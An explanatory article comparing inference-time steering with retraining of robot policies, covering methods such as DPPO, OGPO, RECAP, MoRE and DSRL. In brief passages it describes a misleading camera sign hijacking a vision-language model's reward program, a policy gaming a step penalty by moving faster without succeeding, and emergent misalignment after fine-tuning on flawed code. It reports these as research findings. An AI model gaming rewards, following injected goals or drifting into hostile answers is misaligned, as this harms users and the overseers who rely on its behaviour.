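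Logs help find the cause of a failure. For each decision, a useful log records the steering goal and strength, the versions of the policy and reward, the chosen plan, its imitation and goal scores, any alarm, and any change a filter made. If a car hit a kerb that its plan avoided, the controller or position estimate is at fault. If the plan itself crossed the kerb, the two scores help show whether the goal score outweighed the imitation score or the imitation model was wrong.

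Logs also record near misses, which are more common than accidents. A combination that needed 200 emergency corrections in 50 accident-free runs is riskier than one that needed none. Those corrections don't count as 200 independent tests, because many may come from the same few situations. Engineers can replay recorded scenes with a new reward to see which plans change, but a replay can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new plans.

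### Who may set the goal

Steering lets people change a machine's behaviour without retraining it, so the ability to change the goal needs as much protection as access to the weights. If a stranger changes a car's destination, the imitation prior offers little defence, because the new trip may require only normal driving.

In one sensible division of control, the passenger chooses a destination and sets a few preferences, such as a gentler ride. The operator sets the permitted goals, the maximum steering strength and the priority order. Only the people responsible for safety can change the hard limits, and each change requires new tests. The system should record each request and check who sent it.

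The same rules have to cover goals set indirectly. In VLS, a vision-language model writes the reward program, so a misleading sign in the camera image could in principle change what the robot tries to do. Such a program should have no more permissions than the user. It can select among allowed goals and add preferences, but it shouldn't be able to raise the steering strength, switch off an alarm or edit the safety limits.

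A strict priority order settles conflicts between requests from people with legitimate access, but someone still has to choose the order. A passenger in a hurry and an operator worried about brake wear may each want their own preference ranked second, after safety. When a request is unclear, the monitor by Yuan and colleagues can prompt for clarification. A car already entering the junction may have no time to wait for an answer, so its operator has to decide beforehand what it does without one.

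## What retraining does differently, and when to prefer it

Steering has to act at every decision, whereas retraining changes a policy once and then lets it run as before. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Uncloning*, give the example of a robot that learned to hand people a knife from varied demonstrations, some handle first and some blade first. Nobody at home wants the blade-first handover, so engineers might as well remove it from the policy. They could do this in four ways:

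| Kind of retraining | What the policy learns from | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered retraining | The handle-first demonstrations alone, starting from scratch | The original recordings, labels and a full training run |
| Fine-tuning on new demonstrations | Fresh recordings of handle-first handovers | The weights and people to make the recordings |
| Preference learning | Examples of good and bad handovers | The weights and labelled examples of both kinds |
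| Reinforcement learning | The robot's own attempts and their rewards | The weights, a reward and a safe place to practise |

Filtered retraining and new demonstrations both rely on imitation, so the retrained robot is unlikely to do better than the people in the recordings. Filtering also throws away everything else in the blade-first recordings, such as how to pick up a knife. Preference learning uses the bad examples by raising the probability of good handovers relative to bad ones. With reinforcement learning, the robot can try things that nobody demonstrated and learn from the results.

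### Reinforcement learning with a diffusion policy

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. To do so, it compares each action's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) explains that engineers can't apply PPO directly to a diffusion policy because calculating the probability of a finished action is impractical.

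*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced DPPO, which avoids this problem. Each noise-removal step is a draw from a bell curve, so its probability is easy to calculate. DPPO therefore treats every step as a separate decision and trains the whole chain. But a task with 300 actions and 20 noise-removal steps per action becomes a chain of 6,000 decisions, and the robot needs many attempts to learn which ones mattered.

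Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, reduce the number of attempts by separating the robot's experience from the generation of actions. Their method trains a value function $Q$ on all of the robot's past attempts. It then returns to a recorded situation $s$, generates $N$ candidate actions in the computer and compares each with the group's average:

$$A_j = Q(s,a_j) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q(s,a_i)$$

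The method adjusts the weights to increase

$$\min\big(\omega_j A_j,\; \mathrm{clip}(\omega_j, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_j\big)$$

where $\omega_j$ is the probability of the candidate's whole noise-removal chain under the new weights, divided by its probability under the old ones. If four candidates have values of −10, −12, −12 and −14, their scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the objective gives no further credit once the first candidate is 1.2 times as likely as before. On two simulated manipulation tasks, DPPO took about ten times as long to reach the success rates of an improved version of this method.

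A flawed value function misleads training just as it misleads steering. In many of these tasks, the robot lost a point for every step it left the task unfinished, and the basic version of OGPO quickly learned to move faster while its success rate stalled or fluctuated. When the value function had to work from camera images instead of exact positions, the basic version failed to learn at all. Patil and colleagues improved the results by also training the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. They also used several value functions and ignored any candidate that some scored above average and others below. If three value functions score a candidate at 2, 0.5 and 1 relative to the average, the method uses the smallest score, 0.5. If one of the scores is −0.5 instead, the candidate has no effect.

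### Learning from the robot's own attempts

When a robot practises, retraining can add the unfamiliar situations it reaches to the training data. Researchers at the company Physical Intelligence did this on a large scale with a robot policy called $\pi^*_{0.6}$, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in the paper of the same name. Their procedure, RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
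2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. A program labels each action as good or bad, depending on whether it led to more progress than the value function expected. Expert corrections always count as good.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. At deployment, the robot always receives the "good" label.

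Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps at some point in an attempt, and 50 steps later it predicts only 30 more. The attempt is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction, so the action at that first point scores +20. The program labels the action good if its score passes a threshold set for the task. The label is much like the target return in Decision Transformer, but because it measures progress against a prediction, actions don't get good labels just because the attempt started from an easy position.

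RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. After each round of practice, Amin and colleagues restarted training from the original pretrained weights, because building on the previous round's weights risked gradual drift. The retraining made the robot better at tasks it already had demonstrations for, but did not give users a way to ask for something else.

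Retraining a large policy can mean changing only a small part of it. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained one layer of π0.5 and froze the rest. During practice, the policy proposes actions, a small second network edits them to increase their estimated value, and a value function selects one to carry out. The policy then learns to imitate the actions taken. On five simulated tasks that π0.5 initially completed 40% to 60% of the time, training a single well-chosen layer worked about as well as training all of them. On three real precision tasks, where people could step in during training, both single-layer and full training succeeded in all 30 trials per task.

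On one task, the choice of layer mattered more among the layers that process images and language, where final success ranged from 49% to 93%, than among those that generate actions, where it ranged from 88% to 95%. Jia, Dong and colleagues also ran the trained policy without the editing network and the value function. The policy alone had improved on all five simulated tasks, so its weights had learned at least part of the behavior that steering first produced.

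A policy retrained this way needs no more time per action than before, which helps when the robot has to react quickly. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also accounts for the large model's delay during training. Its real tasks include balancing a ball and kicking one in table soccer.

Changing the weights is also the most direct way to add a skill. New demonstrations can teach a movement that the base policy never proposes. Reinforcement learning can find new movements too, but if the only reward is for success, the robot learns nothing until it succeeds by chance. With a success rate of one in 1,000, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average. Patil and colleagues started from policies with success rates of up to 50%, so their results provide little evidence about teaching a skill from nothing.

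A policy can learn from experience without a change to its weights. *VLRLA* (2026) gives a policy its own past attempts and their rewards as input, and reports better success rates with the weights fixed, including on some unseen tasks. But the policy retains what it learns this way only while those attempts remain in its input.

### Steering and retraining on the same tasks

The closest direct comparison of steering and retraining comes from Wang, Lei and colleagues. Their method, MoRE, removes an unwanted behaviour mode from a trained policy with fewer than 500 small updates to the weights. It first trains a classifier to recognise which mode an action belongs to. It then adjusts the policy to reduce

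$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\text{wanted examples}) + \gamma\,\big[-\log q(\text{wanted modes})\big]$$

where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wanted modes when the policy faces a situation from an unwanted example. If $q$ is 0.2, the bracketed term is 1.6, and if $q$ is 0.9 it is only 0.1. The first term preserves the policy's skill at the behaviour people want.

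The method applies the second term only while the classifier gives the unwanted mode a probability below one half. Once a robot has turned the knife blade first in front of someone, pushing its next action towards a handle-first handover is more likely to spoil the movement than to fix it. After the edit, engineers discard the classifier.

The tests covered four simulated tasks that a robot could complete in two or four distinct ways: pushing a T-shaped block, pushing an object past a wall, pushing an object between pillars, and walking a four-legged robot along a route. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task in the requested way.

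| Method | Push-T | Push-Wall | Push-Pillars | Quadruped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 50.0% | 37.0% | 21.5% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| DynaGuide (steering) | 49.7% | 70.0% | 34.3% | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| Preference learning | 90.3% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| MoRE (weight edit) | 98.3% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 84.3% | 83.9% |
| Filtered retraining | 100.0% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 100.0% | 87.6% |

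DynaGuide, which guides noise removal towards pictures of a desired result, helped on Push-Wall, helped less on Push-Pillars and had no effect on the other two tasks. It also made each decision on Push-Wall take 8.47 times as long, while the edited policy ran at its original speed. Preference learning changed which way the robot went, but it also lowered the average completion rate, regardless of direction, from 90% to 71%. MoRE lowered it to 86%.

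The comparison probably understates what guidance can do. Wang, Lei and colleagues ran DynaGuide and preference learning with default settings, but for their own method they chose one setting for each task from two values. On Push-T and Quadruped, the guided robot still completed every run and split its runs between the two ways about as evenly as before, as one would expect if the guidance was too weak. Stronger guidance might have worked, though it can also make movements incoherent.

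The tasks also suit a weight edit because each one required the robot to keep a behaviour that the policy already showed regularly and drop the others, and none involved a new goal. MoRE requires another weight edit whenever the desired behaviour changes, whereas a DynaGuide user only has to supply different pictures.

Filtered retraining was slightly better on average, but it requires the original recordings. MoRE can use the robot's own runs instead, if someone labels which way each one went. With 100 such runs, it reached 88% on Push-T. It trailed filtered retraining by more on the much larger policy π0.5, where it raised success on Push-Wall from 41% to 72%, compared with 82% for retraining. Wang, Lei and colleagues caution that the edit is not a certified safety layer. In one of the 300 edited runs on Push-T, the robot still completed the task in the unwanted way.

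In another comparison, steering beat fine-tuning when the user asked for familiar skills in a new order. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* extracts a map of task stages from a policy and removes the paths that break the user's request. The robot had to perform five skills in a given order, such as opening a drawer and turning on a lamp. Averaged over four such sequences, the original policy completed all five skills in 51% of trials, a version fine-tuned on a small set of recordings of the right order in 68%, and the steered policy in 86%. This comparison also comes from the steering method's developers, and the method can't produce skills the policy lacks.

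Language models provide a third comparison, in which the aim was to solve mathematics problems more accurately. Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, steer a model by adding fixed directions to its internal representations. They took the directions from the differences between its correct and incorrect answers. The table gives the average accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on six sets of problems:

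| Training | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 18.74% | 18.86% |
| GRPO | 25.47% | 25.81% |
| GRPO with steered practice attempts | 30.34% | 30.85% |

Training supplied nearly all the gain. Steering was much more useful during training than at deployment, because it made the model try different approaches, and GRPO then reinforced the ones that worked. Even random directions raised the trained model's accuracy to 27.76%, so part of the benefit came from variety alone. However, accuracy is an unfavourable test for steering, because a direction can easily make a model more cautious or formal but can't supply a mathematical step the model doesn't know.

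### Freezing the policy and training a small part

Some methods keep the large policy frozen and train a much smaller network to work with it. One of these is DSRL, introduced in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025), which treats the frozen policy as part of the robot. For each situation, the small network outputs the starting numbers $w$, which would otherwise be random, and the frozen policy turns them into an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the small network to output numbers that lead to success.

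Many different starting numbers $w$ lead to almost the same action. If the robot has already learned that closing the gripper now is a mistake, it should avoid every $w$ that would close it, including those it has never tried. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore first learn the value of actions, then calculate which action each $w$ would produce. On one simulated task, this halved the number of samples needed.

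On a real robot arm, DSRL raised success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 in 10 trials to 9 in 10 after about 40 practice attempts. Applied to the large policy π0, it raised success at turning on a toaster from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20 after 80 attempts. On two simulated tasks, DSRL greatly improved π0, while neither choosing among proposed actions with V-GPS nor learning a correction to finished actions made a significant difference.

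The frozen policy still limits what DSRL can do. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested DSRL on ten simulated tasks, using policies that had learned from recordings of general navigation and play and by themselves succeeded at most 3% of the time. DSRL raised the success rate to between 10% and 93% on eight tasks, but it stayed at zero on the other two. A policy with a low success rate may therefore have learned the necessary movements without learning when to use them.

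A residual policy instead adds a learned correction to the finished action:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \Delta(s, a_{\text{base}})$$

When a frozen policy closes the robot's gripper a centimetre to the left of a cup's handle, the correction only has to move the gripper a centimetre to the right. But if the robot reaches for the wrong cup, the correction has to replace the whole movement, so the frozen policy doesn't help.

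Patil and colleagues compared both approaches with training the whole policy, without giving any method the original demonstrations. DSRL did poorly when the starting policy was weak, as in a simulated kitchen, and on tasks that needed high precision. Residual correction worked well with a strong starting policy and did better than full training on tasks with a dexterous robot hand, but it was weak or unstable on most other tasks. Full training did best overall on tasks that rewarded only success. Three developers of the full-training method had also worked on DSRL, so they had less reason than most to treat it unfairly. They note that they used DSRL with flow matching instead of an ordinary diffusion policy, which may have made DSRL less stable.

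RL²-VLA needs no practice on the robot. Tan and colleagues train a small policy by reinforcement learning on the same recordings they used to fine-tune the large one. At each noise-removal step, a program takes a weighted average of the directions in which the two networks would move the plan. Blending starts only when the failure detector raises an alarm. In one real task, the large policy grasped a roll of tape without help, and blending then made the robot lift the tape high enough to clear the side of a toolbox, which the robot otherwise tended to hit. Tan and colleagues report an average gain on a real arm of 17.5 percentage points over the strongest alternative they tested.

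These small networks are quicker to train than the full policy, but each one works only for the reward it was trained on. For example, a robot can't use a starting-number network trained for the toaster to fetch a cup. Such networks suit goals that last long enough to justify the practice, and they leave the base policy intact for everything else.

### What else the training changes

Switching steering off restores the original policy. Retraining can alter behaviour in situations that nobody considered during training, and engineers can undo it only by restoring the old weights.

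The most common side effect is catastrophic forgetting, where a policy loses old abilities when trained on something new. *RECALL* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies only on new recordings of recoveries from mistakes. In one example, even the best version succeeded on only 56.4% of the tasks it was meant to retain and 0.4% of the tasks in the new recordings. Mixing the old recordings with the new ones preserved performance on the old tasks and improved it on the new ones. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting when it taught real-robot tasks one after another by imitation. Retraining on all the accumulated data each time would avoid this but, according to the paper, would be too expensive.

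Retraining can also make a model lose abilities unrelated to the robot's tasks. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, solely on robot control. The model's score on a test of recognising what is in a picture fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary question-answering data did not prevent the damage, so including old data isn't always enough.

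Retraining a robot policy with reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than retraining it by imitation. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) taught policies a series of tasks and found little forgetting with reinforcement learning but severe forgetting with imitation. Imitation raises the probability of a recorded action even if the policy gave it a very low probability, which can require large changes to the weights, whereas reinforcement learning works with actions the policy already takes. The low forgetting also depended on starting from a large pretrained model and limiting the size of the weight changes.

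That result doesn't hold for every model. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained vision-language models on a series of tasks and found catastrophic forgetting with reinforcement learning as well. A KL penalty did not prevent it and made new tasks harder to learn. The penalty compares the old and new policies only in situations that arise during the current training. If a self-driving car trains only on motorways, the penalty doesn't measure how its behaviour changes in a car park.

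Such a penalty can still protect skills that the current task uses. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier project, VPT, in which training made progress and then collapsed when the researchers removed the KL penalty. The paper also found that restricting updates to a small set of directions in the weights reduced forgetting in robot policies.

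In language models, narrow training can also change behaviour broadly without an obvious loss of ability. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training examples presented the flawed code as material for a security class. Nobody seems to have shown the same effect in a robot policy, but the result is a reason to test a retrained policy on tasks that look unrelated to the change.

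### Choosing a method for one robot

Suppose a company runs kitchen robots whose policy takes 60 milliseconds per decision and has to act every 200. The company has the weights and receives four requests:

| Request | How long it applies | In the base policy? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over knives handle first | Permanently | Yes, in half of handovers | Weight edit or filtered retraining |
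| Bring the blue cup, not the red one | One minute | Yes, in half of attempts | Goal input, or choosing among proposals |
| Stop spilling when pouring | Permanently | Partly, with frequent mistakes | Reinforcement learning |
| Open a new kind of cupboard | Permanently | No | New demonstrations, then reinforcement learning |

The company should start by running the base policy and counting how often it does what the new task requires. If the choice of cup depends on one early decision and the policy picks the blue one half the time, eight independent proposals will include it 99.6% of the time. If the robot never opens the new cupboard in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, but even at 3%, 32 proposals would include the right movement only 62% of the time. The robot also has to follow that movement with a dozen others it may not know. Before paying for demonstrations, the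 company should check whether the policy can make each of those movements separately, since DSRL might then be able to connect them.

The choice also depends on the time available for each decision. If guidance slows the policy as much as DynaGuide did on Push-Wall, each decision takes 508 milliseconds, which is too slow for this robot. Eight proposals might fit within the limit if the computer can generate and score them in parallel. If the robot could plan once a second instead, guidance would fit too, and the choice would depend on how long the goal lasts. Guidance would add 448 milliseconds of computing to every decision, so if a weight edit takes two hours on the same computer, guidance will have used more computing after about 16,000 decisions, or four and a half hours of work. The edit therefore uses less computing for a rule about knives that lasts for years, but a request for a cup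 is over long before an edit could finish. Labelling examples and testing the new weights also take time, which makes retraining less attractive for temporary goals.

Limited access to the policy or its training data can rule out the preferred option. If the policy ran on a supplier's server that returned only actions, the company could choose among proposals but couldn't guide or edit the policy. If the server also accepted starting numbers, the company could use DSRL. If the company had the weights but not the original recordings, it could still edit the policy with labelled runs from its own robots, but it couldn't mix in the old data to protect other skills, so it would have to test those skills more thoroughly.

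The company can also combine the methods by retraining the policy to follow the knife rule and pour better, then steering it towards whichever cup someone asks for. Engineers would need to check any value function or steering direction built for the old weights against the new ones. Because retraining can leave a small chance of the old behaviour, the robot should still have a separate check that stops it from holding out a knife blade-first.
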